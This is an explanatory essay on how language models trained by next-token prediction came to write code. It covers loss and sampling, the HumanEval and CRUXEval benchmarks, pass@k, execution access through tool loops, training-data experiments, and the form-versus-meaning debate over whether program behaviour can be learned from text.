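# Code-writing ability in language models: how far next-token prediction explains it, and what it implies for risk

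## What does it mean to predict the next token, and to write, simulate or run code?

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes a piece of text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights by having the network repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Some of those documents contain code, and models trained only to continue text turned out to write working programs. Software developers now widely use AI coding assistants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

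Two claims about safety draw on this history: that a model is safer because it began as a text predictor, and that a model that can write code but not run it is less dangerous than one that can do both. Both claims depend on what "predict", "write" and "run" mean, and everyday talk about AI tends to use these words loosely.

### Predicting tokens and producing text

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often part of a word or a symbol. Code divides into somewhat different tokens from prose. Python, for instance, marks a program's structure by indentation, so Python files contain many runs of spaces. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 models to code. They added tokens for runs of spaces of various lengths, and so needed about 30% fewer tokens for the same code.

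Given any text, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1, and together they are called the probability distribution over the next token. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

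Training needs a measure of how far off such a distribution was. Nobody has to label anything for this, because the document already contains the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token the probability p, the loss for it is −log₂ p, in bits. Should the text go on with "all", the loss is about 1.2 bits; should it go on with "that", about 3.6. The training loss is the average over all m tokens of a stretch of text:

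loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₘ) / m

If the model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the losses are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, and the average is 1.75 bits. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this with more text. The loss never reaches zero, since most texts could have continued in more than one way. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same loss, identifies the lowest possible average loss as the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor.

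The loss formula does not measure whether a program works. If a model predicts every token of a long program well except one minus sign, the average loss hardly rises. But if the model writes a plus sign there, the program will give wrong results.

The model described so far only rates existing text. A simple loop lets it write. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back to the model, and repeats. If the draw gives "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model then assigns most of the probability to "the". Always taking the most probable token produces repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, while drawing strictly by the probabilities produces too many odd tokens. A common remedy is to divide the scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises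 the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

The loop also needs a stopping point. Chen and colleagues stopped sampling when their model, Codex, started a new function or class, because it would otherwise have kept producing code. During training, the model always receives the true text before each token it predicts, but when it writes a program, it has to continue from tokens it sampled itself. This difference matters for long programs because an early mistake stays in the text and the rest of the program continues from it.

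Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of text and code, and it produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that. Part of it is more next-token prediction, on chosen examples such as instructions followed by good responses. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise others; for code, the reward can come from running the model's programs against tests. A post-trained model still produces text one token at a time from a probability distribution, but post-training has changed that distribution. The fact that a model "outputs the next token" is therefore no evidence that it learned only from predicting human text.

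### One function, three acts

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, include this one, given here with different names and a slightly rearranged third line that leave its behaviour unchanged:

```
def extend(items):
    size = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - size, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

The function takes a list of numbers. For a list of five, the loop runs through the positions −4, −3, −2 and −1. Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so −1 is the last item. At each position, the loop appends a copy of the item there to the list.

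Writing code from a description means producing tokens that form a valid program and fit the description. Suppose a user had asked for a function that adds to a list a copy of everything after its first item, so that [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] becomes [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. (This request is hypothetical. Gu and colleagues had another language model generate the function, but not for this purpose.) The five lines would be a believable answer, and a hurried programmer might write them too, but they are wrong. The list grows with every step of the loop, so a position counted from the end soon points to a different item than it did at the start. Counting from the front, with range(1, size), would have worked.

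When a language model fails at writing code, it typically produces plausible code that doesn't do what was asked. In a clearer example, Chen and colleagues asked Codex for a function of four numbers x, y, z and w that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. The code Codex wrote changed y and x correctly, but it left w unchanged and returned only z times w.

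Simulating the function is a different act: stating its output for a given input without running it. The general name for this is execution prediction. It calls for the program state, the values of the variables at a given moment, to be right at every step. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] the states in the loop are these:

| i | item appended | list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 |
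| −3 | 3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 |
| −2 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 |
| −1 | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6 |

Such a sequence of states is an execution trace, and an error in any one state can make the final answer wrong. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The loop would produce this list if the positions still referred to the original five items, and it happens to be what the hypothetical user wanted. However, a single answer is not enough to determine how the model arrived at it.

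The example shows a type of error and should not be taken as the limit of present ability. *CWM* (2025), the report on Meta's Code World Model, gives the model a score of about 94% on CRUXEval's output predictions when it first reasons in words. GPT-4 had reached 81% with written-out reasoning. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that text strings accounted for 73% of the same model's wrong predictions on CRUXEval but only 46% of the outputs. Tokens may be part of the reason, since a model that processes a string as a few multi-letter pieces has no direct access to the individual letters.

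Writing code and simulating it are related but distinct abilities. Gu and colleagues found that the two tend to rise together in base models. But some models trained on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored far higher at writing functions than the model they started from, with no comparable gain in predicting outputs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment with a smaller version of CWM. Adding execution traces to the model's training raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, moved from 18.6% to 18.4%. Repairing software involves much besides writing a function, so the experiment does not prove that the skills are independent, but it does show that a score on either one cannot be read as a score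 on the other.

Running the function requires no prediction. An interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions, goes through the five lines and returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. Gu and colleagues got the correct answers for their benchmark this way. Running needs a computer with the right software, an input, and someone or something to start the program. The program may also crash or never finish. A version of the loop that went through the list itself while appending to it would continue until the machine ran out of memory.

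Running a program can also have effects that describing it or predicting its behavior does not, such as deleting files. Chen, Tworek and colleagues ran Codex's programs inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to contain the effects of the code, because generated programs are often incorrect and publicly available programs have unknown intent.

### Unit tests and pass@k

An interpreter can run a program without error and still return the wrong list, so checking whether the program does what its user wanted requires someone to state the expected result. A unit test is a small program that compares the actual result with the expected one. For the hypothetical request, a test could call the function with [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] and check for [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The five lines fail this test. They would pass a test that used the two-item list [4, 9], because the loop then runs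 only once and reads its item before the list has grown. Passing a test is weaker evidence about other inputs than about the ones tested, so benchmarks use several tests per problem. HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote to evaluate Codex, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

Comparing the text of generated code with a reference solution is a poor test of correctness, because many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity to the reference than correct ones.

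Since sampling is random, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains none that passes. The average over all problems is pass@k.

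Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and a model writes ten programs for each. Three of the programs for A pass, and none for B do. For A, pass@1 is 3/10 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For B, both are zero. Averaged over the two problems, the same programs give a pass@1 of 15% and a pass@5 of about 46%.

Programmers benefit from a model's higher pass@100 score only if they can pick out the successful attempt, which in practice means running tests. A programmer who accepts a single suggestion without testing it gets the model's pass@1 performance, however high its pass@100 score is.

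### Execution access

A language model outputs only text and cannot run a program itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." When a model has execution access, a separate program automatically runs the code the model writes and returns the result to it as more text.

In the procedure the guide describes, the programmer tells the model which operations are available, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and how to format a request. When the model emits a request in that format, the surrounding program extracts it, carries it out and adds the output to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer text and may make another request. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop stops for another reason.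 The code may run on the customer's machine or on Anthropic's servers. With the function above, the model could write the five lines and a test, receive the report that the test failed, and produce a corrected version. A model with execution access that works in a loop of writing, running and revising code is a coding agent.

The surrounding program determines what happens to each request. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents ready-made software that carries out requests automatically, and refers programmers who want a person to approve requests to a loop they control themselves. If a user copies code from a chat window and runs it, the code has its usual effects, but the model has no execution access. The user decides to run the code, and the model receives the result only if the user pastes it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between a model,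 such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

How a model learned to code is therefore a separate question from what the model is connected to. A developer can run a model's programs many times during training, reward those that pass their tests, and then offer the finished model in a chat window where it can't execute code. Anyone with the weights of a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, can write a short loop that runs whatever code it outputs. Training can still affect how well a model uses the tools it is given. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful uses of certain tools, including the one for shell commands, and says that Claude calls these tools more reliably as a result. The surrounding program still determines whether those calls run and what they can reach.

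## How did a text predictor come to write working programs?

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it unveiled in the summer of 2020, on digital books, Wikipedia and nearly a trillion words of blogs, social media posts and other web text. GPT-3's designers had built it only to predict the next word, and its ability to write computer code surprised them, according to The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020).

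Users outside OpenAI produced many of the early demonstrations of GPT-3 writing code. Jordan Singer, a product designer at Square, gave the model several plain-English descriptions of smartphone apps, each followed by code that builds the app in Figma, a design tool. GPT-3 could then write such code for a new description, and the result typically needed only a small correction. Singer did not retrain the model. He put his examples at the start of the text it had to continue, and when earlier descriptions are each followed by code, a likely continuation of a new description is also code. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* describes how the web developer Sharif Shameem adjusted GPT-3 to produce HTML, the markup language of web pages, and obtained page layouts from requests like "a button that looks like a watermelon". The game programmer John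 Carmack called the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code "almost accidental".

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from Python docstrings. A docstring is a plain-language description of what a function does, placed at the top of the function before its code. The researchers considered the ability rudimentary but exciting, since nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. But its training data very probably included a good deal of code, because web pages such as tutorials and forum answers often contain it.

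### HumanEval and the first Codex models

Demonstrations don't show how often a model succeeds, so Chen and colleagues measured success rates on their 164 HumanEval problems. Each problem gives the model a function's first line and a docstring, and the model writes the rest. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied their training data, already holds solutions to many published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contain solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

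Some of the problems resemble simple programming interview questions, and the difficulty varies widely. The largest Codex model passed 90% of the time when the task was to add 1 to every number in a list, 17% when it was to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% when it was to undo an encoding that rotates the characters of a text in groups of three.

In May 2020, OpenAI collected 179 GB of distinct Python files for Codex from 54 million public GitHub repositories. It discarded files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. Chen and colleagues then continued training GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on these files for 100 billion tokens. Such continued training on more specialised data is called fine-tuning. The objective was still next-token prediction, and only the text had changed.

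| Model | Weights | Code in the training data | HumanEval, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | none added on purpose | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% from GitHub | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | 159 GB of Python | 2.0% |
| Codex | 300 million | 159 GB of Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 159 GB of Python | 28.8% |

The smallest Codex model solved more problems than a GPT model a thousand times its size. GPT-J, a general text model whose training data included some code, did about as well as a Codex model one-twentieth its size. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading code-completion product of the time, solved 2.6% of the problems.

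The 0% for GPT is compatible with the demonstrations of 2020. The GPT model in this comparison had 12 billion weights, far fewer than the 175 billion in the GPT-3 that outside users tried. Singer also gave GPT-3 worked examples first, and people who post demonstrations online tend to post the successful ones.

### Which text teaches coding

Chen and colleagues expected GPT-3's training on prose to help, because HumanEval's problems are stated in English. They were surprised to find that models that started from GPT did no better than models that had not been trained on text first. They suggest this may be because the code dataset was so large. The models that started from GPT did reach their final level in fewer training steps.

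This result suggests that code files were enough to produce the skill. If training on books and news had taught GPT-3 something essential about programming that code files lack, the models that started from it should have ended up ahead. Code files also contain English, since programmers fill them with comments, docstrings and descriptive names, so a model trained only on code still gets a lot of practice relating English to Python. With a much smaller code dataset, earlier training on prose might have mattered more.

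Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested the same question from the other direction by varying the share of code in the training data from the start. They trained six models with 470 million weights, each on 200 billion tokens, of which 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% were code and the rest prose. The model trained without code had an average pass@1 of zero on two sets of Python tasks, one of them HumanEval. The model trained only on code did best, scoring 2.6 times as high as the model with 25% code. The paper describes the rise as linear, although 2.6 times the score for four times the code looks more like diminishing returns. Since the total number of tokens was fixed, adding code meant removing the same amount of prose. The experiment therefore shows that prose is less useful than code for learning to program, but not whether adding prose would help if the amount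 of code stayed the same.

The timing of code in training also matters. In another comparison, one model trained on half code and half prose throughout its 400 billion tokens. A second model trained on only code and markup for the first 200 billion tokens and on 90% prose for the rest. Both trained on roughly the same amount of code, but the first scored about 55% higher on the coding tasks. Apparently some of the skill fades when later training is mostly prose.

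The quality of the code had an even clearer effect. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of an all-code training set with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had been formally verified (checked by proof rather than by tests), and the coding score rose by about 45%. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they fine-tuned Codex further on correct standalone functions. They took about 10,000 problems from contest and interview websites and about 40,000 from the test runs of open-source projects, then dropped every problem where all 100 of Codex's attempts failed the tests. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, compared with 28.8% for Codex.

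Both models still learned by predicting the next token. But when developers choose training text in which nearly all the programs work, predicting that text well comes closer to writing correct code. Part of the gain may also come from format, since the training text resembles the short, self-contained Python problems in HumanEval.

### Why predicting code yields programs

Code is unusually easy text to predict. Hindle and colleagues first made this case in 2012, and their article *On the Naturalness of Software* describes how they measured it. They used n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. They trained the models on 90% of a body of text and measured the average loss on the other 10%, separately for English and for ten Java projects. The loss stayed just under 8 bits per token for English but fell below 2 bits for Java in some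 cases. A loss of 8 bits corresponds to a probability of 1/256 for the token that actually comes next, and 2 bits to 1/4.

Much of the difference in predictability between code and English could be due to punctuation. Java requires a semicolon after most statements and a closing bracket for every opening one, and predicting those takes little skill. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) removed such syntax tokens and found code only slightly more predictable than English. It also found that technical English from the programming forum Stack Overflow was about as repetitive as code, so part of the original difference came from comparing Java with English books of every style and period. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) corrected for grammar in several other ways and still found Java significantly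 more repetitive than English. It suggests that programmers stick to familiar patterns because code takes effort to read and write, and notes that legal texts and the writing of language learners are similarly repetitive.

Both kinds of regularity, grammar and habit, help a model learn to write programs. Grammar is the easier part. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on small models, argues that code supplies billions of examples in which brackets and quotation marks almost always come in matched pairs. As for habit, Rahman and colleagues expect programmers to open and close a file in much the same way whatever their program is for, and they found that sequences of calls to Java's standard library were far more predictable than English. A model that has learned these habits will produce valid lines that also do common jobs correctly.

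Regularity explains only part of this ability. Hindle and colleagues' n-gram model captured it well enough to suggest the next token in an editor, but n-gram models use only the last few tokens. To write a function from a description, a model has to use a docstring that may be hundreds of tokens back. Large neural networks can do this, and training rewards them for it because the docstring makes the code after it easier to predict.

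The order of text in the training data affects what a model does well. Chen and colleagues found it hard to get Codex to describe finished code, and relate this to the fact that code normally follows its docstring. To get descriptions, they trained a separate model, Codex-D, on examples in which the docstring came last. Grading by hand, they judged 20.3% of its docstrings correct. Some of the others were plausible text for a GitHub file, such as "I just found this function online".

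Codex imitated the habits of programmers in its code as well. Murati (2022), in *Language & Coding Creativity*, reprints eight programs that Codex wrote for one HumanEval problem, which asks whether a number is prime. The docstring includes the example that 1 is not. Three of the eight programs are correct. Another three are identical to each other:

```
for i in range(2, n):
    if n % i == 0:
        return False
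return True
```

This loop tries every number from 2 up to n − 1 as a divisor and reports that n is prime if none divides it evenly. For n = 1 there are no divisors to try, so it wrongly reports that 1 is prime. A seventh, longer program makes the same mistake. The last one contains only a comment that the function still needs to be written and the instruction `pass`, which does nothing. Unfinished functions are common in real projects, so this is a reasonable prediction of what a GitHub file might contain, but it doesn't test for primes.

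### How much a correct answer is worth in bits

Code files also contain evidence of what programs do when they run. Programmers write tests that state expected results, paste error messages into comments and discussions, and copy transcripts from the Python console, where each typed command is followed by its output. Many docstrings in HumanEval include a small transcript like this. A model can predict such text better if it can infer what the code would do.

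Take a file with this content:

```
def f(items):
    return max(items)

assert f([3, 1, 2]) == 3
```

The last line tests whether the largest item in the list is 3. Suppose a model has read everything through the two equals signs. If it has learned only that a single digit tends to follow, it may give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and its loss on the correct token is 3.32 bits. If it has learned to connect the test with the function and gives "3" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits. The difference is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

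A model can save 1.74 of the 3.17 bits without having learned what `max` does. If it has learned only that results often repeat a number from the input, it can divide its probability among 3, 1 and 2.

The saving also has to be averaged over all the text. If, for illustration, one token in a thousand is of this kind, the average loss falls by only about 0.003 bits per token. If a common symbol makes up one token in ten, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.085 bits, about 27 times as much. A model should therefore learn punctuation and common phrases early, and the results of function calls late, if at all. But one token in a thousand is still 100 million examples over the 100 billion tokens of Codex's training.

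One result from Aryabumi and colleagues fits this account, though it has other possible explanations. They replaced 15% of a model's all-code training data with code-related material: GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its output. The model's coding score fell by 9.4%. Aryabumi and colleagues link the drop to their tests, which use only Python. The model was also small, and any benefit that appears late in training or only in larger models would not have shown up in the experiment.

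Larger models do extract more from the same kind of text. Chen and colleagues found that the loss on Python files that they had kept out of training followed a power law:

loss = (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13

Here N is the number of weights, not counting those that only represent the tokens. According to this formula, each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 9%. Going from 300 million to 12 billion weights lowers it by about 38%, and over that range the share of HumanEval problems solved with one sample rose from 13.2% to 28.8%. The formula described the Codex models well, but it can't hold for arbitrarily large models, because the loss it predicts approaches zero and the loss on real code cannot.

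We can't tell from the formula or the loss which regularities a larger model has added. Still, Codex models with lower loss wrote working programs more often, and a model's probabilities contain some information about correctness. When Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write many programs for a problem and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it was correct an average of 11.6 percentage points more often than a program picked at random. Using the tests to pick a program works much better.

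### Effects of code on other abilities

Developers now use code to train even models that are not meant mainly for programming. Aryabumi and colleagues note that code made up 17% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3, compared with 4.5% for Llama 2. One reason developers do this is the belief that training on code improves reasoning in general. If so, next-token prediction on code would teach models more than how to program.

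Early support came from *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), which compared a model trained on a mixture of prose and code with two models trained on prose alone. The mixed model did better on most of the reasoning tasks, and most of those tasks had nothing to do with code. Aryabumi and colleagues tested different proportions of code. With 25% code, the reasoning score was 3.4% higher, in relative terms, than with none. The score stayed above the prose-only level up to 75% code, but was 18.3% below it with code alone. Factual knowledge was 3.4% lower with 25% code, 31% lower with 75%, and 86% lower with code alone. Training a model first on equal parts code and prose, then on mostly prose, produced a larger gain in reasoning, 8.2%.

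Some of the losses occur because the model is trained on less prose. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) separates this effect from that of code itself by comparing two designs, one in which code replaces prose and one in which code is added to an unchanged amount of prose. It, too, finds both gains and losses, and the tasks on which performance falls include some that involve linguistic structure and knowledge of the world.

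The effects also differ between tasks that look alike. For models with a billion weights, *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports how strongly the share of code in the training data correlates with test accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations are −0.94 and −0.77 for two tests of everyday physical reasoning, but 0.51 for a test of social reasoning. The paper attributes the negative correlations to the lack of descriptions of the physical world in code. It also warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, which applies to the other experiments here as well. In those experiments, models trained without code had no coding ability, while their reasoning in English differed by a few per cent from that of models trained with code.

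### Memorised or generalised

Codex, which was trained on 159 GB of Python, does not mostly paste existing code. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 0.1% of generated pieces of code matched the training data, and the matches were expressions that many programmers use. Codex might still reproduce stored programs in altered form, because a search for identical code misses a copied solution with different variable names. The figure also comes from a discussion of copyright, where OpenAI had an interest in a low number.

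Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a collection of programming problems that includes some from Codeforces, whose solutions appear many times on GitHub. With one sample per problem, the 12-billion-parameter model solved about 4% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. This also suggests that the model could not easily retrieve stored solutions, since it should otherwise have done far better. The test is imperfect because APPS asks for complete programs, while Codex had mostly seen other kinds of code, and because a solution on GitHub may not appear next to the text of its problem.

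OpenAI designed HumanEval to avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data. This largely worked for Codex. OpenAI collected the training files in May 2020 and published HumanEval in 2021, so the published set cannot have been among them. But hand-written problems are not necessarily new. Thousands of programmers have written a function that tests for primes, for example, and Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee novelty.

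The protection ended when HumanEval was published on GitHub in 2021, because any later model may have trained on it. A high score from such a model is weak evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems. A better test compares the model's results on older problems with its results on problems that appeared after its training data was collected. If the model does much worse on the new ones, contamination is a likely cause, but the new problems could also be harder. Researchers can check this by giving both sets to a second model whose training data extends to a later date. If its scores don't drop at the same date, difficulty is not the reason.

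Another way to get unfamiliar problems is to assemble them from familiar parts. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into longer and longer descriptions. The list yields 154,440 sequences of five different operations, and very few of those can have a ready-made solution on GitHub. A model that could only retrieve stored programs would fail on nearly all of them.

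Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to the chain, roughly as if it handled each further step correctly with an independent probability between a third and a half. It had evidently gone beyond memorising whole programs and learned individual operations that it could recombine, though unreliably. Chen and colleagues observe that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two operations can implement a chain of any length.

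Codex also needed far more material than a person does to learn to program. Its training data contained hundreds of millions of lines of code, more than any programmer reads in a career. Even so, Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

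## Can what a program does be learned from text alone?

Codex could combine familiar operations into new programs, though unreliably. Such a model might have learned what the operations do when a computer runs them, or only how programmers tend to arrange them, which is often enough to produce a working program. In 2020, a year before OpenAI published its work on Codex, two linguists argued that a model trained only on code cannot learn what the code does.

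### The Java argument

In the position paper *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of a language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. An English sentence is related to the speaker's intent, such as getting a window opened, and a Java program is related to the function it computes, which assigns an output to every input. A system that has learned the meaning of Java can therefore take a program and an input and give the correct output.

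Bender and Koller's thought experiment starts with a language model of any type, trained for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The training data contains only the code, without a compiler (the software that translates Java into instructions a machine can carry out) or sample inputs and outputs. The model's developers then ask it to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test would be ridiculous and unfair, but they are interested in why the model would fail. They argue that Java code contains no information on how to execute it for a learner that has never observed the inputs and outputs of programs, so more code would not help.

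In Java, the percent sign gives the remainder of a division. From lines such as `page = item % size`, a model can learn where the sign appears and what kinds of names surround it, but these lines don't show that `7 % 3` is 1. Bender and Koller compare this to a problem described by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who doesn't speak Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone because every definition is also in Chinese.

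The comparison fits English better than Java. The word "coconut" refers to a thing that no text contains, but a program's inputs and outputs are very often numbers or text, which a file can list next to the program. Whether a model can learn execution from text therefore depends on what the text includes, and the thought experiment excludes the most helpful kind, which is programs listed with their inputs and outputs.

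Even code without any stated results may contain clues about what its operations do. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), an essay on the debate that followed Bender and Koller's paper, gives the example of arrays, which are numbered rows of values. Working programs almost always read positions that exist, so if a program creates an array with positions 0 to 9 and later reads position `i + 1`, then `i` is very probably no higher than 8. Michael suggests that a model could in theory work out the rules of whole-number arithmetic from a great many such constraints. Programmers keep code that works, and whether code works depends on what its operations do, so the text indirectly reflects their behavior. Michael did not test the idea, and a model might need an enormous amount of code to learn anything this way.

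### The unit-test objection

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer first gave it "the ability to identify and interpret unit tests". In their view, such a learner would have partial grounding, a link to something outside the language, to learn from as well as form.

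Michael disputes that a developer has to supply this ability. Java tests often contain lines like `assertEquals(f(x), 5)`, which check that `f(x)` gives 5. To predict the token after the comma well, a model usually has to work out `f(x)`. As in the earlier example with `max`, getting the value right lowers the loss slightly, so nobody needs to tell the model that the line is a test.

It is also unclear why unit tests should count as something other than form. Bender and Koller define form to include bytes in a file, and unit tests are stored as bytes in files, just as programs are. A test does differ from other code in that it records how a program should behave when it runs, and somebody has usually run it. One can reasonably call this grounding, but then ordinary GitHub code already includes grounding, and the Java argument doesn't apply to models trained on it. The argument may still hold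 for a model trained on code without any stated results, but developers don't normally train models that way.

Michael still sees a difficulty, which is that programmers don't choose their test values at random. In Java, for example, `-7 / 2` gives −3 because Java drops the fraction, while always rounding down would give −4. The two rules agree for positive numbers, so if every test in the training text divided positive numbers, a model could learn the wrong rule without increasing its training loss. A person with a computer could find the right rule by running `-7 / 2`, but a model in pretraining gets only the cases that other people wrote down.

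### What a perfect source of tests could teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what would happen if a learner could pose any test it liked. They imagine an assertion oracle, a source of answers that is always right. Each question names two expressions and a context, which is the text before and after them:

oracle(a, b, context) = 1 if a and b have the same value in that context, otherwise 0

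In ordinary arithmetic, for example, the oracle returns 1 for the expressions 4 and 2+2. It is designed to provide far more information than any collection of code does. If a learner fails even with this oracle, it will also fail with the assertions that programmers happen to have written.

Merrill and colleagues define success as emulation. With the oracle's help, the learner turns each expression into a representation, which can be any piece of data. A second procedure, with no access to the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and has to meet this condition:

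same(rep(a), rep(b), context) = yes exactly when a and b have the same value in that context

The condition must hold for all valid expressions and contexts. It must also hold for every language in a given class, because the learner is not told in advance which one it will face. The learner resembles a language model in that it collects all its evidence before it has to handle new programs.

Their first theorem concerns languages with strong transparency, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic is like this, since 2+6 is 8 whatever surrounds it. A learner can emulate every such language, and the proof consists of a short procedure:

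1. List all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter strings first.
2. Go down the list and ask the oracle, for each string, whether it has the same value as the expression in question.
3. Stop at the first yes and use the position of that string in the list as the representation.

The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the expression itself. In a language of digits and plus signs, the searches for 2+6 and 5+3 both end at the string "8", so the two expressions get the same representation. The search for 2+7 ends at "9". Two expressions therefore share a representation exactly when they have the same value. Strong transparency guarantees that whether they have the same value doesn't depend on context.

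This procedure would be unworkable in practice because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. It also shows how little the definition of emulation requires. The learner must determine which expressions are equal, but it doesn't need a concept of 8 as a number or of what 8 might be used for.

Ordinary programming languages are not strongly transparent. The expression `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`. For their second theorem, Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of small languages based on Python. Their programs look like this, with an ordinary number in place of `n`:

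```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Some programs end with `print(True)` instead. The languages differ only in the value of `M`, which is fixed within each language and is either a whole number or infinity. No program reveals this value. The learner has to find out when `leq()` equals `True`, which happens whenever `n` is less than `M`.

Suppose the learner asks the oracle about programs in which `n` is 3, 50 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. It would get the same answers whether `M` is infinite or 1,001, so it forms the same representations for both languages and treats them alike. But in a program where `n` is 2,000, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second, so the learner is wrong about at least one of them. Asking about larger numbers only raises the finite value of `M` that the learner can't tell from infinity, and it has to stop asking at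 some point. So no computer program can emulate the whole class of languages, however long it runs.

This is a strong result about a narrow question. Merrill and colleagues' definition allows no errors, and they leave open what would follow if it allowed some. A learner that assumed `M` to be infinite after enough yes answers might be right about nearly every program it met. The difficulty also disappears if the numbers have an upper limit. With a limit of one million, a learner can halve the range with each question and needs only about 20 questions. A human programmer who could only put questions to the oracle would fail in the same way, so the proof doesn't depend on any weakness of neural networks.

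Java and Python are also single languages with fixed, written rules. The oracle answers only "equal" or "not equal", whereas the text that language models train on includes manuals, tutorials and the source code of interpreters. In Merrill and colleagues' class of languages, one true sentence stating the value of `M` would be enough for a learner that could understand it. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions don't give enough information to "fully emulate" what expressions mean, and the theorem supports this if "fully" is taken literally. The theorem doesn't establish how well a model can learn a language from a finite amount of ordinary text, or whether the model would go beyond surface patterns at all.

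### An experiment with robot programs

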